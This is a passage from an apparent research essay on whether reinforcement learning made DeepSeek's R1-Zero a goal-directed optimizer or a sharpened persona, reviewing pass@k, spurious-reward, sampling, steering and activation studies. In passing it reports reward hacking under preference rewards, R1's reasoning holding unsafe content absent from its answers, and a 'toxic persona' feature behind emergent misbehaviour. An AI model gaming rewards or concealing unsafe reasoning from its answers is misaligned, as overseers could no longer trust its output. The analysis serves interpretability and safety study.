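| Test and trained model | One try, start → trained | Many tries, start → trained |
|---|---|---|
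| Graph colouring, ProRL | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (2,048 tries) |
| Counting legs, ProRL | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (1,024 tries) |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 10.3% → 19.8% | 61.6% → 61.4% (256 tries) |
| AIME, Qwen3-8B | 19.8% → 28.3% | 68.3% → 66.8% (256 tries) |

On easier problems, a base model needs fewer tries. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them within 64 tries.

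### When reward might discover new strategies

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, accept that right-or-wrong rewards often only sharpen what a model can already do. They expect this when answers must be short (under about 8,192 tokens) and the training questions cover a narrow range, such as one set of contest problems. The model then gains most by repeating whatever has already succeeded, which they call a "rich-gets-richer" effect.

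They think discovery becomes possible when a model can chain skills. Many base models are better at checking an answer than at producing one. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds 10% of the time, and the model always recognizes a correct result. At least one of ten attempts in a single chain of thought would succeed 65% of the time. If the base model starts again after a failed attempt only 5% of the time, it will write ten attempts in a row about twice in a trillion answers. Training with reward could therefore produce a procedure that the base model would almost never carry out, even though every step in it is familiar.

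Pass@k can miss it when a model learns to search for answers and check them itself. If the base model is right on 10% of tries, ten independent tries will include a correct answer 65% of the time, and pass@10 counts each of those cases as a success because the tries are graded against an answer key. A trained model that learned to search and check within a single response could match that score with its pass@1, and the comparison would look like mere sharpening.

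R1-Zero's training used long answers and varied questions, and so meets several of the conditions that Setlur and Kumar set for discovery, but it rewarded only outcomes. In their earlier experiments on a narrow set of mathematics problems, models trained with outcome reward rarely solved problems that the starting model had failed in 256 tries, while models rewarded for progress within the solution solved many of them.

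The other main argument for discovery comes from prolonged training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports on a model from the same Nvidia series as ProRL, with gains of 25.9% on graduate-level science questions and 22.0% on following instructions. These gains don't show whether training made new problems solvable, because the starting model might have solved them with more tries. The results of Wu and colleagues, whose team included four ProRL researchers, answer that question better. On three kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model even at the largest number of tries. Of the 48 questions that only ProRL solved, 39 were outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning may add more where pre-training covered less, but even outside mathematics, ProRL failed to solve 113 questions that the starting model could.

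More training doesn't always increase the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues followed another small model through 300 steps of reinforcement learning, and its pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On two other test sets, its pass@256 rose slightly midway and then fell below where it had started.

*Ring-Zero* gives the evidence closest in scale to R1-Zero. As its trillion-parameter model trained, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The researchers conclude that the model becomes able to solve new problems during an early "discovery" phase, then learns to solve them more reliably during a longer "sharpening" phase.

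The early rise is evidence against the claim that reward only ever narrows a model, though some of it could come from problems that the base model could already solve but rarely finished in the required format. Pass@1024 may have plateaued partly because the test had few unsolved problems left. *Ring-Zero* describes the early gains as unlocking "dormant" abilities and calls pre-trained knowledge a "rigid upper bound". On that description, discovery means reaching something that pre-training had put there, which the looser version of the simulacrum allows.

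### Random and wrong rewards

If reward mostly brings out existing habits, even a bad reward might improve a model's performance. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, rewarding particular wrong answers added 24.1, and rewarding answers by coin flip added 21.4.

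Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to what they call code reasoning. Before training, the model wrote Python in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Training raised the share of solutions with code to over 90%, whichever reward they used.

This is a case of the mechanism in the strict simulacrum reading, because the model already had two styles and shifted towards the better one. But the shift explains only part of the improvement. Increasing the use of code from 65% to 90% would raise accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, and increasing it to 100% would raise accuracy to 60.9%. With coin-flip rewards the model reached about 71%, so something else must have improved as well, even though the reward contained no information about which answers were right.

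The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the coin-flip result to clipping. Random rewards should push each habit up as often as down. With a clipping parameter of 0.2, however, a token with a probability of 1% gets no further push once it reaches 1.2%. For a token at 90%, the limit would be 108%, so clipping never stops its rise. Over many updates, common habits become more common and rare ones rarer.

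Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely a model spreads its choices. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists clipping, memorized test questions, and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations. Memorization is a serious possibility, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On a test that the model could not have memorized, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

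The starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template badly hurts the performance of Qwen base models, so some of the apparent learning could come from undoing the harm done by the prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model's prompt includes a few worked examples.

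The effect doesn't generalize well. Shao and colleagues found that random and wrong rewards nearly always failed on Llama and OLMo-2 models. Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training without correct labels changed the score on AIME 2025, a test newer than the model, by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes that random rewards help only when the starting model can already produce useful behavior from its input. When OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama models were trained on questions made of random tokens, the results depended sharply on whether the questions came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

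Amplified habits are unlikely to explain most of R1-Zero's improvement. Its AIME 2024 score rose by 62 points, while coin-flip rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same exam by about 10. If DeepSeek used a clipping parameter near 10, as it did for R1, clipping would also have favored common habits much less.

### Getting trained performance by sampling differently

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match reward-trained models without further training. If reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model's distribution $p$, then sampling from a deliberately sharpened distribution should do about as well. They chose the power distribution, which gives each whole answer a probability proportional to $p^\alpha$, with $\alpha = 4$. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

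Low-temperature sampling sharpens each token separately, whereas the power distribution favors first tokens that lead to likely complete answers. Suppose an answer can begin with token a, which has one continuation with a total probability of 0.4, or token b, which has three continuations with total probabilities of 0.2 each. With $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling weights the first tokens by $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so it usually picks b. The power distribution weights them by $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so it usually picks a.

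Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for long texts, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program generates a block of text, picks a random earlier point, and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps the old or the new version at random, with odds that depend on the probability the base model assigns to each. It repeats this several times before starting the next block. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling and uses no answer key.

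| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Power sampling recovered most of GRPO's gain in mathematics and outperformed GRPO in programming, which the GRPO model had not trained on. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the main result. But low-temperature sampling alone recovered two thirds of the gain in mathematics. The GRPO model's answers also averaged only 671 tokens, against the base model's 600, so it had not learned to reason at length as R1-Zero did.

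The match does not hold on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to Qwen3-4B-Base with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and on AIME it did no better than always taking the most likely token. Across three pairs of models, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500. In long outputs, the sampler more often fell into repetition or never gave an answer, so a better sampler might recover more. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that modest fine-tuning towards the power distribution raises pass@k, which suggests that sharpening can do more than narrow a model's output.

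Zhang and colleagues then looked for where the trained model makes a difference. They let the base model write each answer but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME.

The trained model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem". When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with "Alright" and gave it no other help, its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the full gain. Persona selection would predict this, because the word suggests someone about to think a problem through, and the base model continues as that person might. But the word may also simply tend to come before careful solutions in the training text.

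The later choices contributed more and are harder to explain by voice alone. In one successful answer, the trained model's "Wait" replaced the base model's choice just after a total, and a check for double-counting followed. Fixed rules for inserting "Wait" reduced accuracy to between 4% and 6%, and to 0.26% when the answer also began with "Alright". Most of the useful replacements were ordinary content words. The trained model seems to have learned which word to choose at a particular point in a particular solution, which a general instruction to sound reflective wouldn't provide.

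Within 256 tries, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, the base model alone solved 61.6%, and the trained model alone solved 61.4%. The trained model's choices were therefore useful even on some problems that it rarely solved by itself. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that these solutions were out of the base model's reach, and the gap between its score and the mixture's is small enough to be chance. They ran the opening-word and "Wait" experiments only on the 4-billion-parameter model.

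### From abilities to personas

People sometimes treat sharpening as evidence for the simulacrum and discovery as evidence for the optimizer. Neither inference is safe.

A model can gain new abilities purely by imitation. Yue and colleagues also tested a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers, and it scored well above its base model at every number of tries. Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which is also pure imitation, with reinforcement learning, using the same base model and the same questions. On Minerva, supervised fine-tuning raised pass@256 from 63.2% to 66.9%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 55.2%. So if R1-Zero solves problems that V3-Base never could, it may simply be simulating a better mathematician.

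Sharpening is compatible with new goal-directed control. If reward built a small mechanism that estimates whether a solution is going well and steers the text towards whatever is likely to earn reward, the base model would still supply every step. Single-try accuracy would rise, pass@1000 might not change, and the base model would have chosen most of the tokens anyway. The replacement experiment found roughly this pattern, which is also consistent with a router. But a mathematician persona with better judgment about when to stop and check would produce the same pattern. Telling these explanations apart requires finding out what determines the choice at the 4% of tokens where the models differ.

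ProRL's 48 new questions and Ring-Zero's early rise are evidence against the strict version of the simulacrum account, which rules out solutions beyond the base model's reach. The evidence is only moderate, because the starting models might have caught up with more tries. The losses are far more common and fit the strict version well. If one kind of writer takes over, the model will less often solve problems that only the other writers could solve, though an optimizer that had settled into one reliable method would also solve fewer of them.

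These comparisons bear on the optimizer reading mainly by limiting how much new machinery the smaller models can have gained. If a base model solves the same problems within a few hundred tries, training can't have added much problem-solving knowledge, though it may have changed the model's control over that knowledge. The evidence is weaker for R1-Zero, because its base model was about 20 times as large as the largest that Yue and colleagues tested in mathematics, and its answers had far more room for chained attempts.

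Nobody appears to have published a pass@k comparison of V3-Base and R1-Zero, although both models are public. R1-Zero's most common answer was right on 26 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, so V3-Base would have to solve at least 27 to overtake it. Sampling 1,024 answers to every problem would take about 31,000 answers per model, less than 1% of the number R1-Zero generated in training. Programming tasks would be a better test than AIME, because lucky guesses would rarely succeed. If V3-Base still failed many tasks that R1-Zero solved easily, that would be strong evidence against the strict simulacrum view.

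## Comparisons of weights and internal activations

Sampling shows which tokens change after reinforcement learning, but not which computations inside the network produce them. To find out, researchers can compare a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, before and after reinforcement learning. They can also record its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it processes each token. On either reading of R1-Zero, most of V3-Base's representations should survive in it, so the important question is which ones produce its reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from smaller models.

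### How many weights changed

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten public models before and after reinforcement learning. Between V3-Base and R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights stayed the same. In the other nine models, between 68.5% and 96.0% did. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

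How many of a model's weights change in training seems to depend mainly on whose text the model learns from. When a Qwen model learned to imitate its own correct answers through ordinary supervised fine-tuning, about 91% of its weights stayed the same. When two other models learned from preferences between texts unlike their own, only about 7% did. Removing the KL penalty and a limit on the size of updates from a GRPO run made almost no difference to the share of weights that changed. R1-Zero always learned from its own answers, so most of its weights should have stayed the same. The same result would be expected if reward only selected among existing abilities while imitation rebuilt the network.

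The 86% figure also depends on rounding, because Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. With a much stricter threshold, the unchanged share fell from 96% to 72% for one model but barely changed for a small DeepSeek mathematics model. They don't report R1-Zero's share at the stricter threshold. They also say R1-Zero was trained for about 8,000 steps, while DeepSeek's revised paper gives 10,400. If the public weights come from the earlier point, they may not reflect much of the late rise in the model's use of "wait".

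### Why a small weight change can have a large effect

The remaining 14% of R1-Zero's weights is about 94 billion weights, more than the largest of the other models has in total. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined more closely, the changes were spread across nearly all layers and not confined to a few simple patterns.

Even a tiny change can alter what a system pursues. A chess program that picks the move leading to the highest-scoring position will play to lose if the sign of the score is reversed, although its knowledge of chess is intact. Language models are more complicated, but small changes can have large effects in them too. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which very small add-on matrices recovered 73% to 90% of a model's reasoning performance.

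Small differences also grow as a model writes, because each token affects the ones after it. In the token-replacement experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base model's average answer length rose from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports the reverse experiment, in which putting a small share of the base model's choices into a trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the base model's level, and sometimes below it.

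A small weight change could therefore give a model a new goal or make it switch from one simulated character to another, and we can't tell which happened by counting the changed weights.

### A backtracking direction in a base model

A network's activations at one layer form a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to concepts or behaviors. Researchers can *steer* a model by adding such a direction to its activations while it writes, then see how the output changes.

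Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for a direction behind backtracking, where a model abandons one approach and tries another. They studied R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model Llama-3.1-8B on R1's answers. GPT-4o marked the places where the distilled model backtracked in 300 of its reasoning texts. Ward and colleagues then ran the *base* model on the same texts and calculated

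$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar{a}_{\text{overall}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is an average activation. The best place to measure the first average was 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, around the start of the previous sentence.

Adding $v$, the direction derived from the base model, to the distilled model's activations made the distilled model backtrack much more. A direction derived from the distilled model itself worked about as well, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would mean identical directions). Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Making words like "wait" more likely didn't fully explain the effect of $v$.

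So fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to respond in a new way to a signal that the base model already computed. Ward and colleagues don't know what the signal represents. It could be a prediction that the writer is about to change course, since the base model computed it while reading text by a writer who often backtracks. It could also track whether a calculation is going badly, which requires no model of a writer. The signal often appeared without backtracking, and backtracking sometimes occurred without the signal, so it is probably one of several triggers for backtracking. Ward and colleagues call their result an existence proof.

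The result is weaker evidence about R1-Zero because the distilled model learned backtracking from R1's examples, which R1-Zero did not have. Distilled models also pick up R1's voice. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that distilled models use "I" rather than "we" more often than ordinary instruction-tuned models do, whereas R1-Zero tends to write "we". It also found that these models separate easy from hard puzzles in their early layers and less clearly in later ones. But the easy and hard groups overlapped almost completely in every model, and the comparison models were instruction-tuned, so this is weak evidence of how reward changes a base model.

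### Steering base models towards better reasoning

Venhoff and colleagues compared distilled models with zero-RL models directly. They studied four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, four models distilled from R1, and QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. For each one they built a hybrid in several steps:

1. They sorted the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, based on its activations.
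2. For each category, they trained a direction that pushes the base model towards the trained model's next token.
3. The base model then wrote the answers. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's activations determined the category, and the program added that category's direction to the base model's activations.

| Trained model | Training | Base model on MATH-500 | Hybrid | Trained model | Gap recovered |
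|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Zero-RL | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Zero-RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Zero-RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Examples from R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Examples, then reward | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

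Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for zero-RL models and 11% for distilled ones. The zero-RL hybrids steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Steering with random directions made the base model worse, and choosing categories at random recovered only 20% to 28% of the gap in two zero-RL models. The improvement therefore depended on both which direction was used and when it was applied.

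Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills its base model already has, while learning from another model's examples changes the skills themselves. They acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could also come from weaknesses in their method. If they are right, findings about distilled models don't transfer easily to R1-Zero.

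The zero-RL result is evidence against the idea that reward had to build these reasoning skills from nothing. But the trained model still determines when and in which direction to steer the hybrid, and the experiment doesn't explain how. As with the token replacements, either a mathematician persona or a character-free mechanism could be responsible.

R1-Zero may also depend on things this method can't recover. On MATH-500, the hybrids recovered only 50% to 60% of the gap for the two larger zero-RL models. The hybrids could write only 2,048 tokens, far fewer than R1-Zero often uses. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B also almost never writes "wait".

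### Features before and after reward

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few *features* from a long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as the end of a paragraph. A *crosscoder* does this for several models at once, so researchers can look for features that exist in one model but not another.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare zero-RL with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B both ways on the same mathematics problems. For each feature they calculated

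$$\frac{\lVert W_{\text{trained}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert W_{\text{trained}} \rVert}$$

where $\lVert W \rVert$ measures how strongly the feature contributes to reconstructing a model's activations. A value of 0.5 means that the two models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to the trained model. Most features were near 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features near 1, while zero-RL produced few.

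This fits the looser simulacrum reading, but it doesn't rule out an optimizer built from shared features. The fine-tuned models also learned from another model's solutions, so the contrast may again depend on whose text each model learned from. The zero-RL models' 50 most distinctive features also changed during training, with little overlap between one checkpoint and the next except near the end.

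Shi and colleagues then looked for features responsible for the trained models' improvement on general-knowledge questions. They took questions that the trained model answered correctly and the base model got wrong, and found 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one that were consistently more active after training. Switching these features off made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of these questions. Amplifying them in the base models made those models answer 12.5% to 56% correctly.

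These numbers are less impressive than they look. The base models started at 0% on these questions by design, so any disturbance that changed their answers could only help, while disturbing the trained models could only lower their scores. The questions were multiple-choice, mostly with four or five options, so random guessing would get about 20% to 25% right. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect was specific to the ones Shi and colleagues found.

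*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tracked features during training, mostly in a small Qwen model that was already instruction-tuned. The largest changes were in the late layers, in features for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting. Steering the starting model with these features raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The share of correct answers in any format rose less, from 27.5% to 33.3%, so most of the improvement was in formatting.

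Another set of features in the same study seems to matter for arithmetic itself. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. Forcing them on in the base model raised accuracy by only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the base model.

This is some evidence for the proposal that reward strengthens circuits that keep themselves active. But a model simulating a focused mathematician would also keep its arithmetic features active. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what keeps the features active.

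Analysis tools can complicate such experiments. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), researchers trained a crosscoder on both a base model and its reward-trained version. Passing the base model's activations through the crosscoder was enough to improve that model's use of software tools by 6.8 percentage points, apparently because the crosscoder carried over some of what the reward-trained model had learned. The features it assigned mainly to the reward-trained model did not account for the whole difference between the two models.

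### Persona features and the streetlight problem

Marks and colleagues collect the internal evidence for their persona selection model. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the chat model made from it. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls the broad misbehavior caused by narrow fine-tuning. The feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

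Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in chat models' activations with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful, professional human characters. Steering a chat model away from that end can make it respond as if it were not an AI. The axis also exists in the base models these chat models were trained from, where it appears to represent Assistant-like humans. This is good evidence that chat models reuse characters they learned in pre-training, but developers had trained these chat models to play a character.

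Marks and colleagues caution that representations a model keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones it learns later. If so, researchers will mostly find reused representations, even if the model has also learned new ones. The autoencoder in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* left about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so the analysis could easily have missed a new mechanism.

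Nobody appears to have published a comparison of activations in V3-Base and R1-Zero. We don't know where R1-Zero lies on an Assistant axis, whether it shares a backtracking direction with V3-Base, or which persona features are active while it solves problems. We also don't know whether changing those features would affect its accuracy.

To test whether R1-Zero solves math problems by simulating the Assistant, researchers could find an Assistant direction in V3-Base's activations, shift R1-Zero's activations along it during AIME problems, and compare the results with those of random shifts of the same size. If the Assistant direction affected accuracy no more than the random ones, R1-Zero probably doesn't rely on simulating the Assistant. It might still be simulating someone else, such as a textbook author, as its use of "we" suggests, so researchers should also test directions for mathematicians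 and teachers.

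## Behaviour outside the rewarded tasks

The two readings should predict different behaviour when a user asks R1-Zero for something that has no correct answer, such as advice on a wedding speech. If the model is simulating a mathematician, it would still show a character while giving that advice, though a rather dry one. If it is an optimizer without a character, it would show only the habits that earned reward in training. DeepSeek published R1-Zero's scores on general tasks but no conversations, and outsiders seem to have published hardly any, so most of the evidence is indirect.

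### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages and tested the model after each one. It calls the three intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Model | Training | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base with accuracy and format rewards | 46.6 | 24.7 | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base fine-tuned on thousands of conversational examples | 71.7 | 50.1 | 59.0 |
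| Dev2 | Dev1 with reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 with rewards for reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness | 83.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 |

IF-Eval checks whether a response meets formal requirements, such as a minimum number of words. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares a model's replies to everyday requests with a reference model's replies.

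DeepSeek trained both Dev1 and Dev3 from V3-Base, so R1 inherited solutions from R1-Zero but not its weights. The examples for Dev1 were R1-Zero's correct solutions, rewritten in a conversational first person. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the motive for this style was "primarily product-driven", and it may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

About 200,000 of Dev3's examples were unrelated to reasoning problems. They covered writing, translation, factual questions and "self-cognition", which presumably means questions about the model itself. DeepSeek also wanted the chain of thought to begin with who the user is and what they need, including needs they haven't stated. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because longer use can lead to reward hacking. The AlpacaEval score still rose by 25 points in that stage.

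### Why Dev1 scored lower on mathematics

DeepSeek attributes Dev1's lower reasoning scores to the small number of conversational examples. That is plausible, but Dev1 never went through R1-Zero's training, so it didn't lose an ability. V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's run. Training on a few thousand examples raised that to 59.0% in Dev1, about 70% of the gain R1-Zero made over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning.

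This is some evidence that V3-Base was already close to being able to reason like R1-Zero. If R1-Zero's skill depended on complex new mechanisms, V3-Base would probably need more than a few thousand rewritten solutions to acquire most of it. But each solution can run to thousands of tokens, and imitation can also teach new skills. Dev1 could also have reached its score through different mechanisms from R1-Zero's.

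The finished R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on two tests. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero scored 75.8% and R1 scored 71.5%. The gap was larger on the Chinese olympiad. DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors". A defender of the optimizer reading could argue that DeepSeek lost something useful when it rewrote the reasoning in a human voice.

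There are more ordinary explanations. R1-Zero had a longer length limit late in training, and R1 also had to satisfy a language reward and learn many other tasks. To isolate the effect of the rewriting, DeepSeek could fine-tune V3-Base once on R1-Zero's original solutions and once on their rewritten versions. If the model trained on the originals did much better, the rewriting had removed something that mattered.

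### What the general scores measure

R1-Zero's low AlpacaEval score may understate how well it can talk to people. To keep long responses from gaining an advantage, DeepSeek showed the judge only the summary that follows the reasoning in each response. DeepSeek's description of the examples for Dev1 mentions that R1-Zero's summaries gave only the final answer.

If R1-Zero did the same on AlpacaEval, the judge may have seen very little of what it wrote. For example, when asked why the sky is blue, R1-Zero could work out a good explanation in its reasoning and then put only "Rayleigh scattering" between the answer tags. The judge would prefer almost any full reply to that. The examples for Dev1 included readable summaries, so part of the increase from 24.7 to 50.1 may come from learning to write one. The same habit could also lower an IF-Eval score, since a two-word answer fails any request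 for 300 words.

R1-Zero did about as well as R1 on some unrewarded tasks with short answers. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it scored 30.3, compared with 30.1 for R1 and 24.9 for the chat model V3. It was also level with R1 on FRAMES, which asks questions about long documents. It did badly on Aider, a programming test that requires edits in a special format, scoring 12.2 against R1's 53.3. Much of its weakness seems to be in presenting answers rather than in knowing things, although it also trailed R1 by 15 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam.

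ARC Prize concluded from R1-Zero that models need supervised fine-tuning to reason across more domains. R1-Zero's low scores on open-ended tasks fit that conclusion, but its scores on factual questions and long documents don't.

The change from Dev1 to Dev2 helps show whether outcome reward damages a model's ability to act as an assistant. Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points. IF-Eval hardly changed, AlpacaEval rose by 6 points, and ArenaHard, a similar test with harder requests, fell by 4. So the model learned little about pleasing users from the reward, but it didn't lose what it had learned from the examples. R1-Zero's low scores are therefore more likely due to missing training than to damage, although R1-Zero, unlike Dev1, was never trained on such examples. Testing V3-Base with R1-Zero's prompt would give a proper baseline.

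A base model can answer requests fairly well when its prompt includes a few sample replies. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B sample replies without the requests that had prompted them, and both models handled ordinary and unsafe requests about as well as when the samples included those requests. With only a template and no samples, their replies were relevant but much worse. DeepSeek's prompt for R1-Zero is closer to the bare template, so a poor score doesn't mean that R1-Zero had lost the ability to play a helpful assistant.

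The same samples could show whether that ability survived in R1-Zero. If they improved V3-Base's replies much more than R1-Zero's, reinforcement learning probably made the helpful character harder to elicit. However, DeepSeek found that examples in the prompt consistently lower R1's performance, and R1-Zero may have the same problem.

### R1-Zero in conversation

There appears to be no systematic account of how R1-Zero behaves in open conversation. Few companies hosted it, and people who wanted to chat with a DeepSeek model could use R1. ARC Prize tested it on puzzles, which are close to the tasks it had trained on. A user named nikitayev reported in *Review of DeepSeek R1 Zero* that its results were "on par with those from today's most advanced AI models", but on a test task rather than in conversation.

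DeepSeek's model card lists "endless repetition" among R1-Zero's problems but doesn't give a rate or identify the requests that cause it. Repetition is a common failure of text predictors, because each repeated phrase makes another repetition more likely. It is also a poor way to seek reward, since an answer that never ends earns none. This is only slight evidence that the model was still a text predictor underneath, because a goal-directed system can also get stuck repeating itself.

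Repetition might even reveal what the network does when its usual voice breaks down. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers asked a chatbot to repeat one word many times, and its output eventually degenerated into text that resembled pre-training data. They interpret this as the Assistant breaking down and the network going back to predicting plausible text. Loops that ended in scraps of web pages would suggest that R1-Zero had done the same, while loops that ended in a fresh attempt at the problem would mean something was keeping the model on its task.

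#### Who it says it is

People often test a model by asking its name. TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT* reports that DeepSeek's public chatbot called itself ChatGPT, and treats this as evidence of copying. That chatbot was not R1-Zero and had gone through assistant training. A model could also learn the name from web pages full of ChatGPT's answers, and V3-Base's training data included some of these pages.

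R1-Zero would quite possibly call itself ChatGPT too. Nothing in its training taught it a different answer, and AI assistants in dialogues written before July 2024 were very often ChatGPT. A single such answer would fit both readings, since an optimizer with no training on the question would also default to the base model's answer.

Comparing R1-Zero with V3-Base would be more useful. Suppose researchers asked both models the question 200 times with the same prompt, and V3-Base answered "ChatGPT" 40% of the time and R1-Zero 90%. Rewarding correct mathematics would have changed who the Assistant is, although no reward depended on its name. Persona selection predicts this kind of side effect, as in the experiment with archaic bird names. Random drift during training could also make one name dominant, so the result would be stronger evidence for persona selection if other traits of the same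 character also became more common.

#### Refusals and safety tests

Nobody appears to have published a safety or personality test of R1-Zero, or of any other zero-RL model. In its own safety tests, DeepSeek compared R1 with V3 and other companies' chat models. Without DeepSeek's external filter, 25.2% of R1's responses to 1,120 questions about subjects such as crime and discrimination were judged unsafe, compared with 17.6% of V3's.

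Outcome reward can't be isolated as the cause of the difference. Both models descend from V3-Base and only R1 had the long training on reasoning, but their fine-tuning examples and preference training also differed. HarmBench, another safety test, gives a more suggestive result. R1 scored 58.0 when the judge saw only its final answers and 35.0 when the judge also saw the chain of thought, so its reasoning often contained material that its answers left out. A safety test of R1-Zero should therefore examine the reasoning too, especially if the final answers are only a few words long.

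If R1-Zero politely refused a harmful request in ChatGPT's usual wording, the refusal would almost certainly come from V3-Base's pretraining data, because DeepSeek never rewarded R1-Zero for refusing or gave it example refusals to imitate. Full compliance would be harder to interpret, because it could come from a helpful character without scruples or from a model that solves problems without playing any character.

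### Continuing text outside a dialogue

R1-Zero's weights are public, so researchers could also run two tests on it that Marks and colleagues ran on Claude. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 received, without chat formatting, a request for a poem and continued the text as part of a notebook file. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 received a user message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets and continued with what looked like the rest of a Python script.

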